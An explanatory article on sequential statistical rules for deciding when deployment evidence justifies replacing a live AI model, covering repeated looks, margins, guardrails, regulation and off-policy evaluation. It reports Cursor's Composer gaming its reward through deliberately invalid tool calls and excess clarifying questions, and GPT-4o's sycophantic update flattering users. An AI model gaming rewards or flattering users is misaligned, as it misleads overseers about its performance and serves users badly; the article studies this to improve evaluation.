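# Sequential statistical rules for deciding when deployment evidence justifies changing a model

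## The decision to change a deployed model, and why ordinary tests fail at it

A sequential statistical rule is a procedure for deciding, after each new piece of data, whether to stop and act or keep collecting. Statisticians developed such rules in the 1940s for inspecting munitions, then applied them to medical trials and, much later, to website experiments. Developers of AI systems now face the same kind of decision. They have a deployed model and a changed version that they suspect is better. As evidence about the change arrives from users, a person or a script has to decide whether there is enough of it to act on.

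The *incumbent* is the version now serving users, and the *candidate* is the changed version that might replace it. The candidate is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the comparison, so that all the evidence about it applies to the same model. At any moment the developer can *promote* the candidate (install it), *reject* it (drop it), or *defer* (keep the incumbent while more evidence comes in). If the candidate is better, deferring leaves most users with the worse model for longer.

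### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs one of the fastest loops for updating a deployed model that any developer has described. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the deployed checkpoint (a saved set of the model's weights). Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards, a training step adjusts all the weights, and the new checkpoint goes through offline evaluations. Cursor deploys it if they show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so several new versions can reach users in a day.

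The speed matters because this kind of training works best on data that the current model itself produced, and those data go stale as soon as the weights change. Cursor had already used the approach on Tab, its autocomplete model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, with a turnaround of 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint.

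For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported three improvements from live comparison: the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. But Jackson and colleagues published these figures without sample sizes, intervals or a stopping rule. They also don't say whether each five-hour checkpoint goes through its own live comparison. The step they describe before deployment is the offline check. An outsider therefore cannot tell how likely it is that any single promotion was a mistake.

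Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and asking a clarifying question put no code at risk, so Composer increasingly asked questions when an edit looked risky. Editing rates fell steeply until Cursor's monitoring revealed the decline and Cursor changed the reward.

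Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in simulation, since real users are trying to get something done and react when they can't. That is a fair point about the clarifying questions, but it is less reassuring about the broken calls, where the failures dropped out before anyone counted them. If 700 of 1,000 tasks succeed, and 100 of the 300 failures turn into broken calls and vanish from the record, measured success rises from 70% to about 78% while users are served just as badly as before. A statistical test on that record would find an improvement, and more data would only strengthen the evidence for it.

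### The vocabulary of testing

An *A/B test* assigns users at random to one of two versions and compares the groups on a chosen measure. Random assignment means that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in the version they get. But even on identical software, two groups of users will produce different numbers by chance.

Suppose each version makes 5,000 edits, and 4,000 of the incumbent's persist (80%) compared with 4,080 of the candidate's (81.6%). Assume for now that the edits are independent. The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the evidence has to overturn. In a textbook A/B test, it is that the two versions perform equally. For a promotion decision, it is usually that the candidate is not better, and exact equality is the hardest case to rule out. If the versions were equal, a gap of 1.6 points or more in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. That figure is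 the *p-value*, the probability under the null hypothesis of data at least as extreme as those observed. It is not the probability that the candidate is no better. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of argument over statistical practice, puts that misreading first among its warnings.

The tester chooses a *level*, written α and traditionally 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The level is the maximum probability of a Type I error, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. In this setting, a Type I error is a *false promotion*, in which the developer installs a candidate that is no better than what it replaces.

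*Power* is the probability that a candidate better by a stated amount gets promoted, and it depends heavily on that amount. If 80% of the incumbent's edits persist and the candidate raises that by 2.28% in relative terms, to about 81.8%, a 5% test needs roughly 7,300 edits from each version to have 80% power. If that gain had built up evenly over twenty checkpoints, testing any one step at the same power would take about three million edits per version, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Fast update cycles tend to produce small steps like these, which are hard to verify even for a company with a lot of traffic.

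Regression checks also suffer from low power. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from real coding sessions by the company's engineers, and Cursor averages accuracy over several passes to reduce noise. Further evaluations cover areas such as ambiguous requests, unwanted edits and user interruptions. A suite like this should catch a large loss of skill, but small losses are harder to detect. On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks with 60% success, run once for each version, a 5% test would detect a true drop of two percentage points only about one time in six (treating the two runs as independent). A result of "no significant regressions" may therefore mean either that there were none or that the check was too small to detect them.

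### What repeated looks do to the error rate

All of this assumes that the tester picks a sample size, waits to reach it, and computes the p-value once. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) calls this fixed-horizon testing and explains why people who run online experiments don't keep to it. To pick the sample size, the tester must guess the effect in advance. An underestimate makes the experiment run longer than it needs to, and an overestimate leaves it with too little power to detect the effect. A dashboard also shows the p-value after every new visitor, so checking it is easy. Testers want to find real improvements quickly, so they keep checking and stop when the p-value is low enough. Using the results so far to choose when to stop collecting data is called *optional stopping*.

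*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) gives the standard figures for how often repeated testing produces a false positive. The table shows the probability that a tester who applies a 5% test at every look will at some point declare a difference between two equally good options. The middle column comes from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The right-hand column contains the 1969 results as reprinted in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003).

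| Number of looks | Error, normally distributed outcome | Error, yes/no outcome with a look after every observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| unlimited | 100% | – |

The yes/no column starts low because the test cannot reject anything before the sixth observation. Even five heads in five coin tosses give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. When each look adds hundreds of new yes/no results, as on live traffic, the middle column is the relevant one. Others have reproduced both columns. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), on the blog Statistics in Seattle, simulated the yes/no case 10,000 times and got 22.7% at 100 observations, and Patra and Jha got 37.6% for 100 looks in a simulated two-group study.

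These figures count false differences in both directions. If only a favourable difference leads to promotion, and an unfavourable one ends the test, every entry in the middle column halves by symmetry. Ten looks then give a false promotion about 10% of the time, which is still about four times the 2.5% the tester accepted for a single look.

Ten looks at accumulating data, each with a 5% test, produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Ten independent tests would do so 40% of the time. The rate is lower for repeated looks because they share data: nine-tenths of the data in the tenth look was already in the ninth. Even so, the rate keeps rising with more looks. Under the null hypothesis, the running total of differences between the versions, S, behaves like a random walk. After n observations (in units where each has variance 1), its typical size is √n, and the 5% test rejects whenever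 S is further than 1.96√n from zero. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem on random walks, implies that S will repeatedly reach nearly √(2n log log n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. A tester who keeps looking is therefore certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, whichever fixed multiple is used as the threshold. The double logarithm grows so slowly that a thousand looks raise the error rate only to 53%.

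Johari and colleagues reproduce the dashboard of an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, and its "chance to beat baseline" still climbs past 95%. They also examine a safeguard that many practitioners trust, which is to wait until the sample reaches the size given by a power calculation based on the observed effect. This rule amounts to another fixed threshold, and in their simulation the error still more than doubles within 10,000 observations.

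Stopping a test when the result looks good distorts the estimated gain as well as the decision. With 500 edits per version and 80% of them persisting, the gap between versions must reach about five percentage points to be significant. A developer who stops then will record a gain of about five points or more, even if the true gain is half a point.

Clinical trials have had a remedy for repeated testing for decades. A trial's organisers fix the number of looks at the data beforehand and apply a stricter threshold at each look than they would for a single test. For an overall error of 5%, Pocock's thresholds are 2.9% with two looks, 1.6% with five and 1.1% with ten. His example is a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last analysis, 34% of patients on one drug combination had responded, against 53% on the other, for a p-value of about 0.04. That difference would have been significant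 in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not meet the 1.58% threshold for five looks. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive", which in the terms used here is a deferral.

The remedy requires organisers to say in advance how often they will look at the data. That suits committees that meet twice a year, but a model developer with a live dashboard, a release script and a candidate that may be obsolete by the evening cannot promise it. Johari and colleagues argue that people are right to want to act on data as they arrive, so the statistics should let them. An *anytime-valid* test allows this because its error guarantee holds at every moment at once, whatever the reason for stopping. In the same simulation where the ordinary test erred in 37.6% of studies, Patra and Jha ran an anytime-valid procedure with a 5% error limit, and it erred in 2.2%.

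### A short history

The mathematics predates the problem of changing deployed models. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games, never going into debt, has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding twenty. Abraham Wald published the first full theory of sequential testing in 1945. He had already used it on munitions, and Ludbrook recounts that wartime secrecy delayed publication. Armitage brought the idea into medicine in the 1950s. In 1974 McPherson explained the repeated-looks problem in two pages that clinicians could read, and Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, date its acceptance by American and European drug regulators to 1998. Around 1970 Herbert Robbins, working with Donald Darling and David Siegmund, built tests and intervals that hold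 at all sample sizes simultaneously. These were little used in practice until web companies began running thousands of experiments. The method of Johari and colleagues went live on a commercial testing platform in January 2015. Since about 2019 Vladimir Vovk, Ruodu Wang, Glenn Shafer, Peter Grünwald and others have rebuilt the field around e-values, which return to Ville's gambling setup and measure evidence as winnings from bets against the null hypothesis.

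### What constant monitoring leaves unsolved

Suppose a developer has a test whose false positive rate stays within its set level no matter how often the results are checked. A new candidate every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If none were better than the incumbent, nearly 90 would still pass at a 5% level per test, and each of those would become the incumbent that produces the next round of training data.

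The source of the evidence also causes problems. Users' reactions train the candidate, and the developer may be tempted to use the same reactions to choose among several candidates and then test the winner, which gives the winner an unfair advantage. The users also change during the test, because different programmers use the model on weekdays and weekends, and people adapt to a new version. Some of the traffic may come from people who want a particular outcome, since anyone who can open accounts can supply reactions and can choose to do so when a decision is close.

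## Deciding in advance what counts as a better model

A developer who looks at the results before deciding what "better" means can nearly always find some measure on which the candidate wins. If two equally good versions are compared on twenty independent metrics, and the candidate has a 5% chance of winning on each by luck, it has a 64% chance of winning on at least one. To avoid this, the developer has to write down the metric, population, reference version, tolerable loss, significance level and deadline before the first observation.

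### The terms of the comparison

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a protocol for AI systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. The protocol replaces that proof with a statistical test. A score r(s, z), between 0 and 1, records how well version s handles input z. A version's utility, U(s), is its average score over a declared population of inputs. The candidate c improves on the incumbent s if μ = U(c) − U(s) is above zero, so the null hypothesis is μ ≤ 0. Before starting the test, the developer freezes both versions, the scoring rule, the way of sampling inputs and the test itself, and sets aside an error probability for the test.

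The score has to be the quantity the developer cares about. Analysts sometimes clip extreme values to reduce noise, but this can change which model appears better. Suppose a candidate scores 0.1 higher than the incumbent on 90% of tasks and 1.0 lower on the other 10%, so it is worse by 0.01 on average. If the analyst clips every difference to at most 0.1 in either direction, the average becomes a gain of 0.08, and with enough data a valid test will promote the candidate. Wu and colleagues accept such a result only as a claim about the clipped score and ask developers to report the raw differences next to it.

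Developers need to define the population just as carefully, including whether each request or each user counts once. Suppose a tenth of users send 60% of the requests, and the candidate succeeds two percentage points more often for them but two points less often for everybody else. The candidate's overall success rate is then 0.4 points higher if each request counts once, but 1.6 points lower if each user does. Either count is defensible, but a developer who chooses one after seeing both results is choosing which model wins.

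In a test with a single look and 80% power, lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.1% cuts the risk of a false promotion fifty-fold but requires only about two and a half times as many observations.

The deadline keeps a deferral from going on forever. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), the manufacturer gives every candidate a maximum waiting time, after which it can no longer be approved. The deadline also limits how much traffic the test can use, and therefore how small a difference it can detect.

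### How much worse is acceptable

A *superiority* test has the null hypothesis μ ≤ 0, so rejecting it shows a gain. A *non-inferiority* test has the null hypothesis μ ≤ −ε, where ε is the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss the developer will accept. Both tests use a lower confidence bound, which is calculated from the data by a method that gives a number below the true difference 95% of the time. The developer can call the candidate superior if the bound is above zero, and non-inferior if it is above −ε.

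Non-inferiority is a stronger claim than "no significant regression", because the candidate fails unless the evidence rules out an unacceptable loss. On the hypothetical 500-task benchmark with 60% success, if two versions had identical scores, the lower confidence bound on their difference would be about −5 points, so the candidate would fail a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

Small margins require large samples. If both versions truly succeed 80% of the time, showing non-inferiority within one percentage point takes about 19,800 observations per version (at a 5% significance level and 80% power). Halving the margin raises that to nearly 80,000.

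Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, point out that the error guarantee applies only to the stated margin ε, which analysts can rarely justify objectively. They propose that analysts report the smallest margin the data support and let decision makers work out the consequences of a loss of that size. Critics object that a margin taken from the data will always pass the test. Ng, one of these critics, argued in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would confirm such a margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by its use to decision makers, and that a fixed margin suits only those whose losses depend solely on whether the effect falls within it.

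A release script needs a margin, even though harm rarely starts at an exact threshold. A developer who sets the margin after seeing a lower bound of −1.3 points will be tempted to decide that a loss of 1.5 points was tolerable all along. It seems best to fix the margin for the decision beforehand and to publish the bound as well. Candidates with lower bounds of −0.2 and −1.9 points both pass a two-point margin, and whoever reviews the next update should know which bound the previous one had.

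### An acceptability rule

Feng and colleagues combine the two kinds of test. Under their rule, a candidate is acceptable if it is not worse than the current model by more than the set margin on any endpoint (a metric regulators use to judge the software) and is better on at least one. For endpoints m₁ to m_K with margins ε₁ to ε_K, the candidate f′ may replace the current model f if m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k.

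One example is ContaCT, software that flags suspected blockages of large blood vessels in brain scans. It flagged 87% of real blockages (its sensitivity) and left 89% of clear scans unflagged (its specificity). In a hypothetical comparison, there are two candidates to replace it, with a margin of two percentage points on each measure. Each version is tested on its own set of 10,000 scans with a blockage and 10,000 without.

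| | Observed change in sensitivity (lower bound) | Observed change in specificity (lower bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | −1.0 points (−1.8) | +3.0 points (+2.3) | passes |
| Candidate B | −3.0 points (−3.8) | +6.0 points (+5.4) | fails |

With only 2,000 scans of each kind, A's lower bound on sensitivity would be −2.8 points, and the developer would have to defer.

B fails although its gain in specificity is twice as large as A's. Among 1,000 scans of which 100 show a blockage, B would miss three more blockages than the current software and raise 54 fewer false alarms. B is worse overall if one missed blockage does more harm than 18 false alarms. A developer who knows how many false alarms do as much harm as one missed blockage could combine both endpoints into a single weighted score and test that. The acceptability rule suits cases where nobody can agree on that number,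 because it caps the loss on each endpoint however large the gain elsewhere. Within the cap, however, the rule does not require the gain to outweigh the loss, so it would also accept a candidate that loses 1.9 points of sensitivity and gains 0.1 points of specificity.

Applying the rule repeatedly can also make the software worse. Suppose one update loses 1.5 points of sensitivity and gains 0.5 points of specificity, and the next gains 0.5 points of sensitivity and loses 1.5 points of specificity. Both updates are acceptable under the rule, but together they leave the software a point worse on both endpoints. This happens even if the developer knows every value exactly, so statistical error isn't the cause. Feng and colleagues call such gradual deterioration *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, and it occurred regularly in their simulations of policies without an overall error guarantee.

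The developer should therefore also choose the reference version in advance. Comparing each candidate only with the original version limits the total loss, but it can let through a candidate that is worse than the incumbent. If the original succeeded 80% of the time and the incumbent succeeds 86%, a candidate at 81% would pass despite being five percentage points worse than the incumbent. Comparing only with the incumbent allows the drift just described. A cautious developer requires the candidate to pass both comparisons.

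### Several metrics at once

A *guardrail metric* is one that must not get worse by more than its margin, whatever else improves. A coding agent might have guardrails for latency, cost, unwanted edits and security flaws. If every guardrail has to pass, the developer can test each one at the full significance level, no matter how many there are.

Suppose the candidate breaches one guardrail, such as latency. The developer can promote it only if the latency test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other tests can only block promotion, so the probability of a false promotion is at most 5%, however many guardrails there are and however closely they are correlated.

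Extra guardrails reduce the power to approve a good candidate. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 35% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires nearly 98% power on each test. Guardrails for subgroups need especially large amounts of traffic. If testing a one-point margin takes 19,800 observations per version, testing it for a group that sends 2% of the traffic takes about a million total requests per version.

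If a gain on any one of five independent metrics is enough for promotion, and each is tested at 5%, a candidate that improves none of them has a 23% chance of passing at least one test. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of metrics, so each test uses 1%. This keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, however the metrics are correlated. At 80% power, a test at 1% needs about 60% more data than a test at 5%. A developer can avoid needing the extra data by naming one primary metric in advance and ignoring gains on the rest.

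Feng and colleagues' rule requires a candidate model to be non-inferior on every endpoint and superior on at least one. With K endpoints, the developer can test each for non-inferiority at level α and for superiority at α/K. If the candidate breaches a non-inferiority margin, the non-inferiority tests keep the risk of promoting it at or below α. If it breaches no margin but improves no endpoint, the superiority tests impose the same limit. Every unacceptable candidate falls into one of these two cases, so the overall limit is α, not 2α.

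### Harms too rare to measure

Some guardrails track events that should never happen, such as deleting a user's files or giving dangerous medical advice. Seeing no events in a small sample is weak evidence that the true rate is low. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

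A candidate that handles 10,000 requests without deleting anything could still have a deletion rate as high as three in 10,000. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 300 deletions daily. To lower the upper bound on the rate to one in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 requests without a deletion. If one deletion occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of requests, and the developer needs around 474,000 requests.

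Comparing two versions is even harder. If the incumbent causes a certain harm once in 10,000 requests and the candidate causes it twice in 10,000, a one-sided test at the 5% significance level needs roughly 185,000 requests per version to detect the difference 80% of the time. All these figures assume that the developer notices every event. If monitoring catches only half of them, zero detections in n trials give an upper bound of 6/n on the harm rate. Developers can get more information per trial by testing offline on inputs chosen to provoke the harm, but the resulting bound doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

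### A checkpoint or a training procedure

The developer must also decide whether the test is for approving a frozen checkpoint or a frozen training procedure. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two, which are easy to confuse. For a checkpoint, each observation is a new input scored on both versions of the model. For a training procedure, such as one with a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), each observation is a pair of fresh training runs, one with the old procedure and one with the new.

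A million requests served by one checkpoint provide a lot of evidence about that checkpoint, but only one training run's worth of evidence about the procedure that produced it, and that run may have been lucky. Suppose a new procedure improves the final score by half a point on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. Detecting the gain with 80% power at a 5% level takes about 50 pairs of runs. If each run took five hours, as one of Cursor's update cycles does, running all 100 one after another would take about three weeks.

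Certifying the procedure wouldn't show that each model it produces is better than the incumbent either, because the result concerns the average run and some runs will produce a worse model. In a small demonstration on ImageNet-100, an image-classification task, Wu and colleagues' system approved one checkpoint, continued training from it, and then rejected the next candidate. A developer who releases several checkpoints a day therefore needs evidence on each one, even if the training code hasn't changed in months.

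### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a valid test on the right checkpoint can lead developers to promote a worse model if the metric poorly reflects what matters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before launch. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users seemed to like the new model in small A/B tests, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch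 evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the model because it gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to the testers' impressions.

OpenAI did not publish the size of its A/B tests or their stopping rule, so outsiders cannot check the statistics, but nothing in its account points to a statistical fluke. Users probably did prefer the flattering answers in the short run, and a larger sample or a stricter significance level would only have confirmed it. The training had also pushed the model toward such answers, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. When a developer trains a model to win approval and then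 tests it by approval, the test cannot show whether the model won that approval in the wrong way. Similarly, when broken tool calls went unpenalized at Cursor, the model scored better without doing better work.

The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Those results applied to the individual changes, while users received the combination.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) because of what it had seen in early use. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and offering some updates to volunteers first. It also said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the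 evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

In the terms of the acceptability rule, OpenAI added a guardrail and gave its testers a veto. The guardrail could have stopped this update if the evaluation measured sycophancy well, but it only covers a failure that someone has already thought of. The veto is meant to catch other failures. It leaves the error guarantee intact, even if the testers' reasons for using it aren't specified in advance, because it can only turn promotions into non-promotions. It reduces power, however, since testers will sometimes block a good model. Letting enthusiastic staff promote a candidate that had failed its test would void the guarantee.

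### Advance specification in law

US law now recognises this kind of planning for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows a manufacturer to change an authorised device without a new application if the change follows a *predetermined change control plan* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved or cleared. The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law.

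In its December 2024 guidance, FDA recommended that manufacturers specify the study design, metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for every planned change. They should compare the modified device with both the original and the last modified version, since comparing only with the latest version can miss a gradual decline. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not implement the change. The manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable after, say, a corrupted data file, but a company that looks for such causes only when a change fails raises the chance of a false pass. If that chance is 5% per test, two attempts can produce a false pass nearly 10% of the time.

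One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely matches Feng and colleagues' rule. A manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin relative to the original device. Because the plan specifies in advance which metric must improve and which must stay within the margin, each test can use the full significance level. In another version of the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict a patient's decline before it begins. The plan didn't cover that use, so the manufacturer would need a new submission to claim it. The FDA writes the baseline and the margin as letters and expects the manufacturer to supply and justify the numbers.

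The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published similar guidance in August 2026. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which is also non-binding, calls for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful.

The European Union's AI Act has a shorter provision for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory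 preamble, adds that the changes must have been assessed at that time. Neither passage prescribes a margin, an error level or a statistical test. For medical devices that keep learning, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, consider it unclear how this exemption fits with the EU's separate device regulation.

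## Collecting comparable evidence from live traffic

After settling the metric and the margins, the developer needs to compare the incumbent and the candidate in a way that isolates the effect of changing the model. The developer can assign users to versions at random, run both versions on the same inputs, or use the incumbent's logs to estimate how the candidate would have done. These methods are better than running the incumbent one week and the candidate the next, because a holiday or a large new customer could change the second week's results.

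### Assigning users at random

Each user would have one outcome with the candidate, y(c), and one with the incumbent, y(s), but the developer sees only one of them. Suppose the user gets the candidate with probability p. The *inverse-probability-weighted score*, D, divides the observed outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it, with a minus sign for the incumbent. So D is y(c)/p for a user who got the candidate and −y(s)/(1 − p) for a user who got the incumbent. Given everything that happened before the user arrived, its expected value is

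E[D | past] = p × y(c)/p − (1 − p) × y(s)/(1 − p)

E[D | past] = y(c) − y(s)

which is the true difference for that user. A single score is a poor guide. With an even split, a success counts as +2 for the candidate or −2 for the incumbent, and a failure counts as 0. But the average over many users settles near the true average difference.

In *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2022) build anytime-valid intervals from these scores. They treat the outcomes as fixed and only the assignment as random, so they don't need to assume that users are alike or that one day is like the next. But the result then applies only to the users who took part, and extending it to future users requires a further argument.

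Because p cancels, it may differ from user to user and may depend on anything that happened earlier. A developer can give the candidate to 5% of users and raise the share after a good first day, as long as each score uses the share at the time that user arrived. Ham and colleagues analyse a Netflix experiment in which the company kept adjusting each person's chance of getting another message based on that person's earlier responses. The probability must stay away from 0 and 1, since a user who could never have got the candidate provides no evidence about it.

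The assignment must not depend on the outcome that the score will weight. Suppose 1,000 users get each version, both versions succeed 80% of the time, and the router retries every failed candidate request on the incumbent and logs it only there. The candidate's log then shows 800 successes in 800 requests. If the incumbent succeeds on 80% of the retries, its log shows 960 successes in 1,200 requests. Although the versions are equally good, the candidate's raw success rate is 20 percentage points higher than the incumbent's and its weighted score is 16 points lower.

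Random assignment exposes some users to a candidate that may be worse, so a cautious developer will want a small p, but this increases the variance of D. If both versions succeed 80% of the time, the variance is 3.2 with an even split and about 81 when 1% of users get the candidate, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many users. The developer can reduce the variance by subtracting a prediction, made from earlier data, from each outcome before weighting it. This doesn't change the expected value of D, because the prediction cancels. With an even split, subtracting 0.8 from every outcome cuts the variance from 3.2 to 0.64, so the test needs a fifth as many users.

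### Running both versions on the same inputs

Requests vary in difficulty, and a random split may by chance give one version more of the easy ones. Running both versions on every input removes that source of noise. On most inputs, both versions succeed or both fail. The evidence comes from the *discordant pairs*, the inputs on which exactly one version succeeds. Each is a win or a loss for the candidate, and the difference between the two success rates equals the share of inputs that are wins minus the share that are losses. If the candidate is no better, a discordant pair is no more likely to be a win than a loss, so the developer can test the pairs like tosses of a coin.

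Pairing can greatly reduce the data needed. Detecting a rise in persisting edits from 80% to about 81.8% took roughly 7,300 edits per version with separate groups. If the two versions disagree on only 6% of inputs, running about 1,400 inputs through both would be enough, and about 84 of those pairs would be discordant. The size of the gain still depends on the number of ties. A candidate that wins 30 of 40 discordant pairs is probably better, but if those pairs came from 100,000 inputs, its measured success rate is only 0.02 percentage points higher.

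*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied paired tests to small language-model agents that repeatedly edit their own instructions. The usual practice is to keep any edit that raises the score on a small set of problems, here 40. In runs with exactly one large improvement available, that practice accepted an average of three or more edits per run, and 30–42% of the accepted edits brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. Two paired tests, one with a fixed sample size and one anytime-valid, accepted only the real improvement, which was easy to detect because it was worth more than 50 percentage points. In a repeat experiment with an available gain of about 18 points, the anytime-valid test captured about 14 points, again with no false acceptances.

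Small differences are harder to detect because versions that behave alike rarely disagree. In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao replayed stored outputs on four sets of tasks to compare several ways of using a language model under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. The leader varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison was close to significant at the 5% level. In the comparison with the strongest evidence, the two methods' results differed on only three of 120 prompts. Three prompts are too few to reach that level, because even if two methods were equally good, all three would favour the candidate one time in eight.

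The main weakness of pairing on live traffic is that the user normally sees only one of the answers. Nobody keeps or deletes the candidate's edit, complains about it or asks a follow-up question, so the developer has to score it with automated tests or a model acting as judge. The inputs also depend on the incumbent's earlier answers, so by the tenth message the candidate is continuing a conversation that might have gone differently had it been answering from the start. For an agent that runs commands, the developer also needs a separate copy of the user's files, because the two versions can't both edit the originals. Showing users both answers side by side lets them react to each, but it measures which answer people prefer at a glance, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had done well on that kind of evidence.

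### Estimating from the incumbent's logs

If the incumbent makes some of its choices at random, its logs already contain examples of what the candidate would have done. *Off-policy evaluation* reweights the logged actions to estimate the candidate's average reward. Each action gets an *importance weight*, w, equal to the candidate's probability of choosing it divided by the incumbent's. The estimate is the average of w × r, where r is the reward that followed the action.

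Suppose that on ambiguous requests the incumbent asks a clarifying question 1% of the time and edits the code otherwise, while the candidate would ask half the time. In 1,000 logged requests, the incumbent asked about ten questions. Each question gets a weight of 50, and each of the 990 edits gets about 0.5. Those ten questions therefore carry half of the total weight. If one of the ten users had reacted badly instead of well, the candidate's estimated success rate would fall by five percentage points.

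In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) used such weights to build an anytime-valid method. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value at once. They compute one for the average of w × r − r, whose expected value is the candidate's reward minus the incumbent's. In their *gated deployment*, the incumbent serves everyone while the candidate stays in staging. The developer promotes the candidate if the whole interval is above zero and drops it if the whole interval is below zero.

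Karampatziakis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digit recognition, with a candidate about 17 percentage points more accurate than the incumbent system that produced the logs. At a 1% error level, the log-based method reached a decision after 657 samples, compared with 440 for an A/B test, 220 of which used the candidate. If the candidate had been worse, the A/B test would have exposed 220 users to it and the log-based method none. But collecting the logs made the incumbent less accurate, because it had to pick a digit at random a tenth of the time to keep every weight at or below 100. This accounts for part of the 17-point gap.

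*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removed several restrictions. Its method lets the incumbent change its probabilities as it learns, does not require the developer to know the largest possible weight, and can use a prediction of the reward to reduce noise without biasing the estimate. In the paper's example, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most treated patients have a weight of 5, but a method built around the largest possible weight must allow for 1,000, which makes its intervals much wider. The width of the paper's intervals depends instead on the variation seen in the data.

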